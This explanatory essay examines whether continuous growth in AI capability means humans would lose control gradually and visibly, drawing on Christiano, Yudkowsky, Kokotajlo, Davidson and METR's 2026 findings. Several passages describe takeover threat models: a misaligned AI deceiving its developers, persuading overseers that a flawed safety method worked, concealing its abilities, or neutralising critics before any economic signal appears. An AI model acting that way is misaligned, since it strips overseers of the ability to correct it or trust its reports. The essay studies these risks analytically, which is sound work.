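# Whether continuous growth in AI capability implies a gradual and observable shift in control over the world

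## The argument from continuous progress and the claims it joins

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence's influence on the world grows from modest to overwhelming. People who study the risks of AI have long disagreed about how abrupt it would be. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated the question with Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Hanson expected something like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors contributing over decades. Yudkowsky expected a leap to superintelligence within a few hours to a few years, as the blogger Scott Alexander recounts in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

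Many researchers now expect AI capability to grow continuously, with each system only somewhat better than the one before it. This expectation often comes with a second claim, that humans would also lose control of the world in small steps and would see it happening. Clara Collier's *More Was Possible* (2025), a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, comes close to stating the link outright. In the book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that humanity gets a single attempt at a safe superintelligence. Collier replies that if progress is continuous, even if it is also fast, "it follows that we'll have more than one shot at the goal."

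Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. AI capability grows continuously.
2. So the economic impact of AI grows smoothly and visibly.
3. So control passes from humans to AI gradually, if it passes at all.
4. So visible harm marks its passing, in time for people to respond.

Few people defend all four lines in this form, but anyone who infers "we will see it coming" from "no sudden jumps in AI" relies on something like them.

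### Capability, output, control and harm

Capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it. World output is the total value of the goods and services the world produces in a year. Effective control is the ability to make a decision and have it carried out against opposition, which differs from having the formal authority to make it. Harm is damage to people or to things they value.

The owner of a small building firm has a bookkeeper who learns contract law, pricing and scheduling over one winter. The bookkeeper is now more capable, but the firm earns the same as before because the bookkeeper's duties haven't changed. In spring the owner hands over quoting and scheduling, and earnings rise by a third. She still reads every contract and could replace the bookkeeper the next day, so she has kept control while output has grown. Then she stops reading the contracts. After two years,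 only the bookkeeper knows the passwords and the suppliers' terms, and the staff and the bank take instructions from the bookkeeper. The owner keeps her title but can no longer reverse a decision the bookkeeper wants to keep. Earnings have stayed steady during that time. If the bookkeeper is honest, or merely patient, the owner may not lose any money for years.

The example simplifies control by treating it as something one person has and another lacks. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that human control comes in degrees and at several scales, starting with how far individuals direct their own lives, and that people can lose it without any AI gaining it. One of its cases is the Dutch benefits applicants whom an automated system wrongly flagged for fraud. This complicates the search for a warning sign, because adding up the control AI systems hold is not enough to measure how much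 humans have lost.

Writers also differ on whether they count loss of control as a harm in itself. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control in AI* (2025), which applies a method of accident analysis from engineering, describes both usages. Some writers treat the loss as a harm regardless of what follows, but more commonly it is treated as a hazardous state that may or may not lead to harm. The argument from continuous progress depends on the second usage because it treats harm as evidence that control is slipping, and loss of control cannot be evidence of itself.

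### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The best-known case for the early premises comes from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In 2018 he defined slow takeoff to mean that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and that an eight-year doubling will similarly come before a two-year one. Output now doubles about every 25 years, or grows just under 3% a year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling means 100%. Christiano predicts that growth will spend some time at around 19% before it reaches 100%.

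Fast takeoff is the negation of this. Matthew Barnett, who collected the rival definitions in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, noted a further possibility, that output never doubles in a year.

History mostly fits the pattern. The research group AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for any doubling in *n* years that came without an earlier doubling in 4*n* years or less. Its *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) reports two apparent exceptions, one between 10,000 and 4,000 BC, for which records are sparse, and one between 4,000 and 3,000 BC. The Industrial Revolution is not an exception.

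Christiano expects the pattern to hold because a weaker version of a technology is easier to build, so it arrives first. It is also nearly as useful, so it has already had large effects by the time the full version appears. By this reasoning, a very powerful AI system will come before an incredibly powerful one and will produce almost as much growth and military capability. He granted that nuclear weapons were a large exception, and according to Alexander he still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

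Critics object to the second part of the argument, the move from similar technology to similar impact. In a written exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky called this move "a massively invalid reasoning step." He argued that a precursor with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. Chimpanzees have most of the human brain's design but nothing like the human effect on the planet, and no cryptocurrency with nearly all of Bitcoin's ideas was doing a tenth of its transactions a year earlier. Christiano replied that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so usefulness should rise more evenly. This reply is reasonable where a market rewards each small improvement, but it is weaker for abilities that developers are not trying to sell, which presumably include the ability to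 escape human control.

Christiano inferred less about control than the four-premise argument does. He thought output was a good indicator of other large effects, including military advantage. His reasoning also counts against a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others if it chooses to, because he expected whoever was slightly behind to have nearly the same capabilities. He expected policymakers to have a few years to understand what was happening, but thought people could easily fail in that time if they had not prepared. He did not conclude that humans would keep control or that they would notice losing it, and his later accounts of AI failure include gradual ones.

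### Continuous, slow and observable

"Slow takeoff" is an unfortunate phrase because it suggests three properties that can occur separately. Growth is continuous if it has no jumps. It is slow if it takes a long time compared with some relevant process, such as a legislature passing a law. It is observable if the people who would have to respond can tell that it is happening.

Continuous growth can be very fast. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff "slow" only if it lasts decades or centuries, and "moderate" if it lasts months or years, so Christiano's slow takeoff could well be Bostrom's moderate one. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* uses the label "continuous, but fast" for hyperbolic growth, which world output has roughly followed over the past 10,000 years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so an eight-year doubling is followed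 by doublings of four years, two years and one year. Growth over this stretch has no jumps and meets Christiano's definition of slow takeoff. But statisticians could confirm the four-year doubling only once it was over, so a government that waited for confirmation would have only about two years before the one-year doubling began.

In *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023), the researcher Tom Davidson modelled takeoff in terms of computing power. He defined takeoff as the period between AI able to do 20% of tasks and AI able to do all of them. Although he assumed no discontinuities, he gave about a 15% chance that takeoff would last under one year and about a 60% chance that it would last under five. Alexander, reviewing the work in *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, compared such a takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but which nobody would want to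 ski down.

Continuous growth, even when slow, can also produce an abrupt result through a threshold effect, meaning a large change in outcome when a smoothly changing quantity passes a critical value. Suppose an investor buys one percent of a company's voting shares each month. The fifty-first purchase is the same size as the others, but it lets the investor outvote all the other shareholders combined. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) describes a mathematical model with such a threshold. In the model, people practise a task less as AI gets better at it, and past a critical level of AI performance, human skill collapses instead of declining in proportion. The collapse is a prediction, not an observed event, though the paper proposes the sudden drop as something researchers could test for.

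Whether people can observe continuous progress depends on what they measure. Alexander imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year, but which outsiders can gauge only vaguely. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and everything changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Anyone who later finds the right scale will see that progress was steady, but that is little help to the people who were living through it. People's use of AI can also lag behind its ability. In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives only a 50% chance that the gap between AI being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and actually doing half of them will be shorter than ten years.

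### Whether the inference holds as a matter of probability

An argument is deductively valid when its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are true. The example of the investor's shares shows that continuous growth does not strictly entail a gradual transfer of control. This is a weak objection, because most good arguments about the future are not deductively valid either. The useful question is whether continuous growth makes a gradual, visible shift likely.

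Continuous growth in AI capability seems to make a gradual, observable shift in control more likely than sudden growth would. In *Will AI see sudden progress?*, Katja Grace (2018) thought the world could be taken over "without a step change in anything", but considered this less likely than a takeover with one. Without jumps, it is harder for a single project to get far ahead of its rivals. Weaker systems also come first, and developers can study how they fail. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* builds on the same idea, that society is safer when it has time to react.

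Humans could be more likely to see a loss of control coming under continuous growth than under sudden growth, and still be unlikely to see it. An argument also becomes less certain with each probable step it adds. If each of this argument's three inferences has a probability of 0.8, given that everything before it held, then all three hold with probability 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. With 0.9 at each step, the probability is about 0.73. These figures are illustrative, and they are lower bounds on the probability of the conclusion, since humans might see the loss of control coming by a route the argument leaves out. Still, someone who is confident of every step should be noticeably less confident of the conclusion.

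The evidence is also much better for the argument's first claim than for its last. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* calls the base rate of large discontinuities across technologies "extremely low" and finds no convincing reason to expect AI to be different, while treating the question as open. That supports the first claim. But these discontinuities are jumps in measures of technological progress, so their frequency provides little evidence about how often political or military control changes hands abruptly.

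Technical alignment researcher Max Harms made a related point against Clara Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He agreed that a long period with weaker systems would be valuable because people would learn from it, but denied that this learning amounts to extra attempts at the dangerous system. He compared the problem to deflecting an asteroid that astronomers have spotted late. Earlier space missions provide relevant experience, but there is still only one chance to deflect the asteroid, because the consequences of a miss would be global and irreversible. Harms added that developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, none blatant enough to make most of them change course. Collier replied with the narrower claim that the book's scenario needs a radical discontinuity between the first artificial general intelligence and the systems before it.

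The gradualist can give a stronger answer by denying that any one system will be critical. If many systems take on responsibilities bit by bit, no single release has to be perfect, and people can use what they learn from each one to correct the next. This depends on people still being able to make corrections late in the process, which continuous growth in capability does not guarantee.

### The point of no return

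The point of no return is the time after which humans have lost most of their ability to prevent a permanent loss of control, whether or not harm has appeared. In practice, it may be a period of years rather than a single day.

The point of no return can come before a visible takeover for several reasons. An actor with a decisive strategic advantage may wait to use it, and nothing need look different until then. An economy may come to depend so heavily on AI that no government could afford to withdraw it, even with every official still in office. People may have lost skills they would need, and in the model behind *The enrichment paradox*, they regain a lost ability orders of magnitude more slowly than they lost it. Or developers may have a dangerous system safely contained while competitors are months from building their own, with no time left to persuade them to stop. In that last case,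 the takeover might be years away but already very hard to avert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the corresponding author of the AI Impacts study of past doublings, argues that the point of no return could well come before world output speeds up at all.

### Where the argument can break

The argument can fail at the step from capability to economic output. AI systems may be able to do far more than they are doing, because regulation limits their use, adoption is slow, or the systems conceal their abilities. Economic statistics would then understate how capable they are.

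The argument can fail at the step from capability to control. A small gain in strength may be enough to win a contest that was previously too risky to start. Many AI systems that had served their users well may also turn against them at about the same time. In either case, control would shift abruptly even though no system was much more capable than its predecessor.

The argument can also fail because control may be lost before any harm is visible. Humans may give up control piecemeal, for sensible reasons, to systems that keep delivering what people asked for. Any damage would come later, and by then the people who noticed it might be unable to act on it.

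## Whether economic output would show the change in time

Economic output might not speed up until after the point of no return, which would make it useless as a warning of a change in who controls the world. It still seems a natural measure to watch because governments track it every quarter, and Christiano uses it to define slow takeoff.

Kokotajlo (2020) argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* that the point of no return will probably come before growth in world GDP (gross domestic product, or total output) speeds up. He counted growth as having sped up if it was clearly above the usual 3% a year, perhaps 9% or more. In a later review of the essay, he wrote that most of the risk from AI seemed to him to lie in scenarios where the point of no return comes first.

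### Two effects of one cause

Kokotajlo thought that only advances in AI were likely to make the world economy grow much faster within twenty years. He expected fusion power and space mining to come too late, and robots to help only because AI had become better at seeing, moving and following instructions. Faster growth would therefore be a delayed effect of AI capability. A point of no return brought about by AI would also be an effect of AI capability, but knowing the date of one helps little in predicting the date of the other unless both depend on much the same skills and follow those skills after similar delays.

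This can be written as a simple inequality. Let *G* be the year in which AI first has the skills to accelerate growth, and *g* the number of years before those skills show up in output. Let *C* be the year in which AI first has the skills to bring about a point of no return, and *c* the delay before it does so. Output speeds up first only if

*G* + *g* < *C* + *c*.

Suppose AI that could transform the economy arrives in 2030, but companies need six years to build factories, get permits and retrain staff, so output doesn't accelerate until 2036. AI that could win a political struggle arrives in 2032 and needs only one year to win. The point of no return then falls in 2033, three years before the boom. These dates are invented, but they show that economically useful AI can come first and still give no economic warning. Even if output accelerated before the point of no return, the warning would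 be useful only if people had enough time left to confirm the acceleration and act on it.

Kokotajlo puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together. That seems fair, but it supports only part of his view. Uncertainty about the two dates makes them unlikely to coincide, but it doesn't indicate which is earlier. He accepts this and says the point of no return could also come as growth accelerates or years afterwards. To show that the point of no return will probably come first, he needs reasons to think *C* is early or *c* is short.

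### How the point of no return could come first

AI might become good at politics or war before it becomes good at everything an economy needs. People have often been wrong about which skills would be hard for AI. Its abilities could also take effect sooner in politics or war than in the economy. To accelerate the world economy, companies have to design and test new products, build factories and displace established firms that have already paid their fixed costs. Conquest is sometimes quicker. Kokotajlo points out that Hernán Cortés took two years to conquer Mexico, though he grants that many wars last longer. Modern wars also consume enormous quantities of industrial goods, so an AI would need either an industrial base or people willing to let it use theirs to win one. This makes a shift in control through politics more plausible than one through war.

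A second reason is that new AI capabilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. Kokotajlo imagines a system that costs a million dollars a day and directs a political faction from behind the scenes. That is $365 million a year, which a government or a large company could easily afford for one exceptional adviser. A million such systems, enough to replace the workforce of a large industry, would cost $365 trillion a year, more than three times the world's output. One system could therefore change who governs a country while having almost no effect on economic growth.

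Governments might also hoard the technology. In a cold war between superpowers, much of the best AI research might not be for sale, and output would follow its previous trend because nobody had used the technology commercially. Anyone relying on published statistics would not know how capable the systems were, though some officials would.

In the least dramatic scenario, which is perhaps the most important, a misaligned AI neutralises the people who would otherwise stop it and so does not have to defeat an army. If its developers trained it with a defective safety method, it needs only to persuade those in charge that the method worked and that the critics are paranoid. Many respected people will probably be saying so already. When Kokotajlo wrote this, he described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and bloggers, but it has since grown. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief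 executive of the AI developer Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down, as Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. An AI would now have to persuade more people, though still far fewer than it would take to transform the world economy.

Rapid research could also produce dangerous AI systems before economic growth rises, even if those systems have no political skill. If AI speeds up the development of better AI, companies may still be rolling out one generation of systems when laboratories have built several more. By the time that generation raises growth, one of its successors might already be dangerous.

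One objection is that there are many more ways to be economically useful than to take over the world, so some acceleration in growth should come first. *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, a second version of the essay, replies that AI has to automate an unusually large share of human tasks, say 30%, to raise growth noticeably. Kokotajlo thinks that by then it may well have automated enough tasks to make some point of no return possible.

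Kokotajlo's reply looks better the more general AI systems are and the more closely their skills are related. AI does not acquire skills at random. A system that can plan a marketing campaign can probably help to plan a political one, and people might supply whatever skills the system lacks. If AI did acquire skills at random, growth would almost certainly accelerate before a takeover became possible. Suppose a takeover required five particular skills and AI had automated a random 30% of all tasks. The chance that all five were among them would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

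### Two takeoff stories

Kokotajlo would rather define a slow takeoff by the conditions that would help people respond to it: small failures come before catastrophic ones, the AI systems involved differ from one another, many people are worried, capability is spread over many projects, and the world already looks strange. He tells two stories to show that economic growth figures may not indicate whether these conditions hold.

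In the first story, takeoff is slow by his definition but growth jumps. New technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. An AI that deceives its developers needs less time to take control, because it only has to neutralise its opponents. People see the danger coming, since weaker AI systems are already very profitable and some have failed in public, but the point of no return passes while growth is still about 3% a year. By the time the older inventions reach the whole economy, much more powerful ones exist, and growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at 30%.

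In the second story, takeoff is fast but economic growth rises gradually. A government and a large technology company requisition the country's main computing centres and build an AI of roughly human level. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is poor at recognising and handling objects but good at science and at predicting people. It soon neutralises its opposition, and the point of no return passes quickly. The economy changes slowly because the system is expensive and the restrictions officials placed on it take time to overcome. World output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

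The second story is a more serious problem for relying on output. Growth meets Christiano's definition, including the four-year doubling, but humans have already lost most of their influence. Kokotajlo presents both stories as possibilities and gives neither a probability, so they show that output could mislead people but not how likely this is.

### Whether deployment delays would shrink

Christiano discussed the essay with Kokotajlo and still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano's main reason was that AI products will have far shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy a system and speed up the economy in the months or years before anyone built a substantially better one. In his 2018 essay on takeoff speeds, Christiano had written that then-current AI took a long time to deploy, very powerful AI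 would take little time, and the systems in between would take an intermediate amount.

In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he also predicted that the preparations would be visible. Companies would invest trillions of dollars, bid up the price of components and expand semiconductor production. AI would improve factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Some governments might forbid this, but he thought it unlikely that all of them would.

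In the same debate, Yudkowsky expected growth to stay at around 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone, partly because of regulation. Scientists can already design a vaccine in about a day, and most of the remaining time goes on getting permission to sell it, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save almost no time. Governments also restrict house-building, and much of the cost of an aeroplane comes from regulation. In one of his examples, a company has the technology for a true self-driving car, but the world ends a few years before regulators would have approved it. On this view, AI has little effect on output until it is powerful enough to bypass the regulators, and by then growth statistics no longer matter.

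Yudkowsky's point about regulation also applies to a gradual shift in control. Rules and slow institutions could keep economic growth near its trend while control moved to AI over several years. Someone who finds his three-second catastrophe far-fetched still has to explain why output would show the change in time.

Christiano's smooth path for output also requires people to keep putting AI to use about as fast as it improves. He said a hard takeoff was very likely if people were unwilling or unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day changed their minds. By then, unused capability would have built up.

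Christiano and Yudkowsky also looked for a prediction they could bet on. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe, but added that this growth might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky thought such growth would be hard to achieve.

The history of older technologies gives Kokotajlo some support. Commenting on Kokotajlo's essay, Matthew Barnett cited a summary of research by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt. They found that steam engines, electric motors and computers all required costly reorganisation, and that such technologies may at first lower output and productivity. A country's growth could therefore slow early in an AI transformation. AI may be an exception, since it could do part of the reorganising itself, but past experience does not suggest that growth responds promptly.

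### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* defines two terms that help describe this disagreement. The speed of capability takeoff is how quickly AI systems improve as they collectively approach and pass human intelligence. The speed of impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world goes from significant to transformative, on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

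A fast capability takeoff makes a fast impact takeoff more likely, but either can outpace the other. If regulations and safety concerns keep advanced AI out of the economy and then weaken over many decades, impact rises slowly even though capability rises quickly. If each generation of AI is easier to adopt than the last, impact may rise faster than capability. In Davidson's extreme case of this, which resembles Yudkowsky's forecast, regulation prevents almost all economic effects of AI until a misaligned system takes power by force, and then all of its impact comes at once.

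AI's impact can also vary between domains, since scarce equipment may hold it back much more in manufacturing than in persuasion or cyberattacks. In Davidson's growth model, if the stock of machines and buildings and the level of technology stay fixed, even unlimited AI thinking would multiply output by only about four. Under those conditions, an AI workforce could grow tenfold while output less than doubled. Davidson still uses GDP to measure impact, because it tends to rise with military power and technological progress. But he warns that economic signs may appear only long after AI has acquired dangerous capabilities.

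Davidson's own forecasts from 2023 concern capability. He treated the climb from 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to all of them as a distance to cover at a certain speed. The distance was "effective compute", meaning the amount of computing power used in the largest training run multiplied by the quality of the software. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point, or four factors of ten. Better software, cheaper hardware and higher spending would together supply about half a factor of ten each year, so the crossing would take

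4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years.

A fuller model, in which AI helped with the research, cut this to about five years. When Davidson ran the model many times to reflect his uncertainty about its inputs, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years, according to the summary from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy.

The model leaves out delays between developing AI and deploying it. The summary estimates that AI at the 20% mark could add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable. Kokotajlo, Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree about whether companies would do so, so the three-year median cannot settle their disagreement.

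These numbers are now mainly of historical interest. Davidson's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, and recent forecasts are much shorter. Many of them respond to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd from Anthropic's internal data. In it, Anthropic's Claude models lead the company's research by the middle of 2027 and come close to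 automating it fully by the end of that year. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

Both forecasts extend recent trends in AI research, without modeling the whole economy or predicting when output will accelerate. If they are roughly right, capability could change greatly within months, and output would keep up only if companies adopted AI far faster than they adopted earlier technologies.

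### European conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo's main historical example is European expansion. By 1700, he writes, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. Their ships dominated the oceans, and they held forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet the Industrial Revolution is usually dated from about 1760, and in his reading world growth really picked up only around 1850. In the year 1000 nobody could have said which civilisation, if any, would dominate the world, but by 1700 the outcome was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it.

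Christiano once compared slow takeoff to the Industrial Revolution, but ten to a hundred times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years. The world might be past a point of no return for that long before economic output showed it.

Long-run estimates of output fit this account reasonably well. Davidson's report includes a table of doubling times based on data compiled by David Roodman.

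| Doubling of world output completed by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1100 | 1,055 |
| 1500 | 539 |
| 1820 | 223 |
| 1870 | 83 |
| 1913 | 33 |

A doubling in 223 years means growth of about 0.3% a year. Anyone watching that figure in 1700 would have had little reason to think that one part of the world was taking control of the rest.

The table also suggests an objection, which is that growth was already accelerating, very slowly, while the conquests took place. The doubling completed by 1500 took about half as long as the one before it, and each later doubling took less than half as long as its predecessor. National figures show this more clearly, since Britain was growing unusually fast well before it industrialised. Estimates from the Maddison Project, a database of long-run economic history, put the population of what is now the United Kingdom at 2 million in 1000, 3.9 million in 1500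 and 8.6 million in 1700. That is growth of about 0.14% a year in the first period and 0.39% in the second, compared with about 0.09% and 0.18% for the world. Living standards changed little over these centuries, so population is a rough guide to output.

When a reader raised these figures, Kokotajlo accepted that the case supported him less than he had thought. He also agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better indicator than world output, because an acceleration should show up there first. But historians reconstructed these figures long afterwards, and nobody in 1600 had national accounts. Growth could also rise briefly for other reasons, as it did when populations recovered from plague. Even a well-informed observer might not have been confident of a new trend until about 1700, by which time most of the Americas were under European rule.

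Another objection is that European technology was only one of several causes of the conquests. Disease killed a large share of the population of the Americas, and smallpox struck the Aztec capital during Cortés's campaign. Cortés also fought alongside many thousands of local allies, above all the Tlaxcalans. It is unclear what would correspond to smallpox in an AI takeover.

The outcome was also less settled in 1700 than Kokotajlo suggests. The Mughal Empire ruled most of India, the Qing dynasty ruled China, and Europeans controlled very little of the African interior. Britain's conquest of India began in earnest in the 1750s and took about a century, and European powers divided up most of Africa after 1880, when industrial growth was well under way. European domination clearly came before the economic boom in the Americas, but in much of Asia and Africa the two overlapped or the boom came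 first.

Kokotajlo himself warned against relying heavily on historical analogies. The European case shows that world power can shift before the change appears in world output, but one episode with so many peculiarities cannot establish how often this happens.

### AI revenue and AI research in 2026

Spending on AI can raise national output before AI has made anyone more productive. A new data centre counts towards output when a company builds it, whatever its AI later achieves, so this growth is weak evidence of how useful AI is.

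AI companies' revenue gives a stronger signal. In reply to one objection, Kokotajlo agreed that the market value of leading AI projects would be a much better guide than world output, and revenue is similar. Todd calculated in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an annual rate of eightfold.

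The apparent acceleration may come from adding two steady trends together. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the combined growth rate moved towards tenfold even though neither company's growth had sped up. Todd asked whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total.

Rapid growth in one industry can also go unnoticed in total output for years. Suppose an industry earns $100 billion in a $100 trillion world economy and triples every year. It adds $200 billion, or 0.2% of world output, in the first year, then 0.6% in the second, 1.8% in the third and 5.4% in the fourth. Although the industry grows at the same rate throughout, its contribution in the first two years would be easy to miss among the usual fluctuations in the world economy. These figures also overstate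 its contribution, because some of its revenue would replace sales elsewhere.

METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, an AI laboratory, where they interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. The main public measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, on which scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

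Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks were analysed, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Cotra worked out how much AI would have to speed up researchers to produce such an effect. Capability grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. If algorithms had supplied half of the earlier growth and compute kept growing at its old rate, algorithmic progress would have to triple for overall progress to double. Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra assumed that algorithmic progress had become two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If progress depends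 equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, then

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute).

If experiment compute stays the same, doubling the rate of progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra arrived at a very uncertain figure of about ten. Anthropic's staff had informally estimated a twelvefold speed-up.

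On these figures, AI multiplied the effective labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, but this only roughly doubled the pace at which the company's models improved, because other factors, such as computing power, also limited progress. The effect on national output could be smaller still, because output also depends on how fast companies adopt AI.

METR's finding was also hard to see from outside. Mowshowitz observes that anyone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise continued at its old pace, and that the acceleration became clear only when METR added Anthropic's unreleased models. Many people were surprised, including METR's own team. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and METR reported that the company had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information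 that could speed up other AI developers. As a result, the public cannot check much of the evidence for the finding.

Anthropic had published its own account in August, which put the speed-up from AI at less than double. METR also read a private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Its central estimate was just under two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. One of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

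Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied only public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the capabilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve.

It is too early to look in national statistics for the acceleration METR found. METR measured benchmark scores at one company, and the link between those scores and useful work is uncertain. A change that began in late 2025 would have had little time to affect national productivity by autumn 2026, even if companies adopted AI unusually fast. Christiano and Kokotajlo would both expect some delay, so ordinary growth in 2026 would not favour either view. Telling the views apart requires knowing whether the delay is shrinking as AI improves, and one year of data is not enough to establish that.

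But people can learn that AI research has sped up without waiting for economic statistics. METR published its estimate within days of finishing its work at Anthropic, probably long before anyone could have inferred the speedup from GDP. This was possible because Anthropic let METR's staff in, and Anthropic decided how much of the evidence they could publish.

None of this is evidence that humans have lost control of anything. A company can improve its models twice as fast and still decide what they do, whether to release them and when to switch them off. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, although METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

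## How a small gain in strength can transfer control

Whether people keep control of their AI systems depends partly on how strength affects who wins when two sides want incompatible things. In a battle, a takeover bid or a vote, one side usually gets most of what is at stake, and a small gain in strength can change which side wins.

### The contest success function

Economists describe such situations with a contest success function, a formula that converts two sides' strengths into a chance of winning. The best-known version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock:

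*p* = *x*ᵐ / (*x*ᵐ + *y*ᵐ).

Here *x* is one side's strength, *y* is the other's, and *p* is the chance that the first side wins. The exponent *m* measures how decisive strength is. A side twice as strong as its opponent wins two times in three if *m* = 1, about 94% of the time if *m* = 4, and about 99.9% if *m* = 10.

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that *p* can also stand for the share of the prize that each side takes. If *m* is below 1, each addition to a side's strength brings it less than the one before. If *m* is above 1, each addition brings more than the one before until the side's chance of winning reaches (*m* − 1)/(2*m*). That is 37.5% for *m* = 4 and 45% for *m* = 10, so in decisive contests a growing side gains fastest shortly before it matches its rival's strength.

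Suppose a faction has a 10% chance of taking control and is growing stronger relative to its opponents. Its odds of winning, *p*/(1 − *p*), equal (*x*/*y*)ᵐ. For its chance to reach 90%, the odds must rise from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so its relative strength, *x*/*y*, must rise by a factor of the *m*th root of 81.

| *m* | Rise in relative strength needed | Time at 10% growth a month |
|---|---|---|
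| 1 | 81-fold | 46 months |
| 4 | 3-fold | 12 months |
| 10 | 1.55-fold | 5 months |

Strength grows at the same smooth rate in all three rows. With *m* = 1, the outcome stays in doubt for almost four years, but with *m* = 10 it goes from unlikely to likely in less than half a year.

These times assume that the opponents' strength stays constant. If one side's strength grows by 10% a month and the other's by 8%, the first side's relative strength rises by only about 1.9% a month, and the same change takes about five years with *m* = 4 and two years with *m* = 10.

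In another version of the function, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the two strengths:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*k*(*y* − *x*))).

Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited battles on an open field with full information, and the difference version suited conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. In the difference version, a constant percentage lead can become decisive because both sides grow. With *k* = 0.04, strengths of 110 and 100 give the stronger side a 60% chance of winning. If both sides grow tenfold, to 1,100 and 1,000, its chance rises to 98%. This assumes that *k* stays the same, but it may fall if each unit of strength counts for less in a larger contest.

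In the difference version, one side can also give up without a fight, so control can pass with no battle to observe. In one of Hirshleifer's examples, the first side values the prize at 400 and the second at 100. The first commits about 66 to the contest. The second commits nothing, because it can expect to keep about 7% of the prize anyway, and any resources it used to resist would be worth more than the extra share they won.

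### Lanchester's square law

In 1916 the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published equations for a battle in which every soldier can fire at any enemy. Each side loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. The smaller side therefore shrinks faster, and as its fire weakens, the larger side loses soldiers more slowly. Under these equations, a force's fighting strength equals the effectiveness of each soldier multiplied by the square of the number of soldiers.

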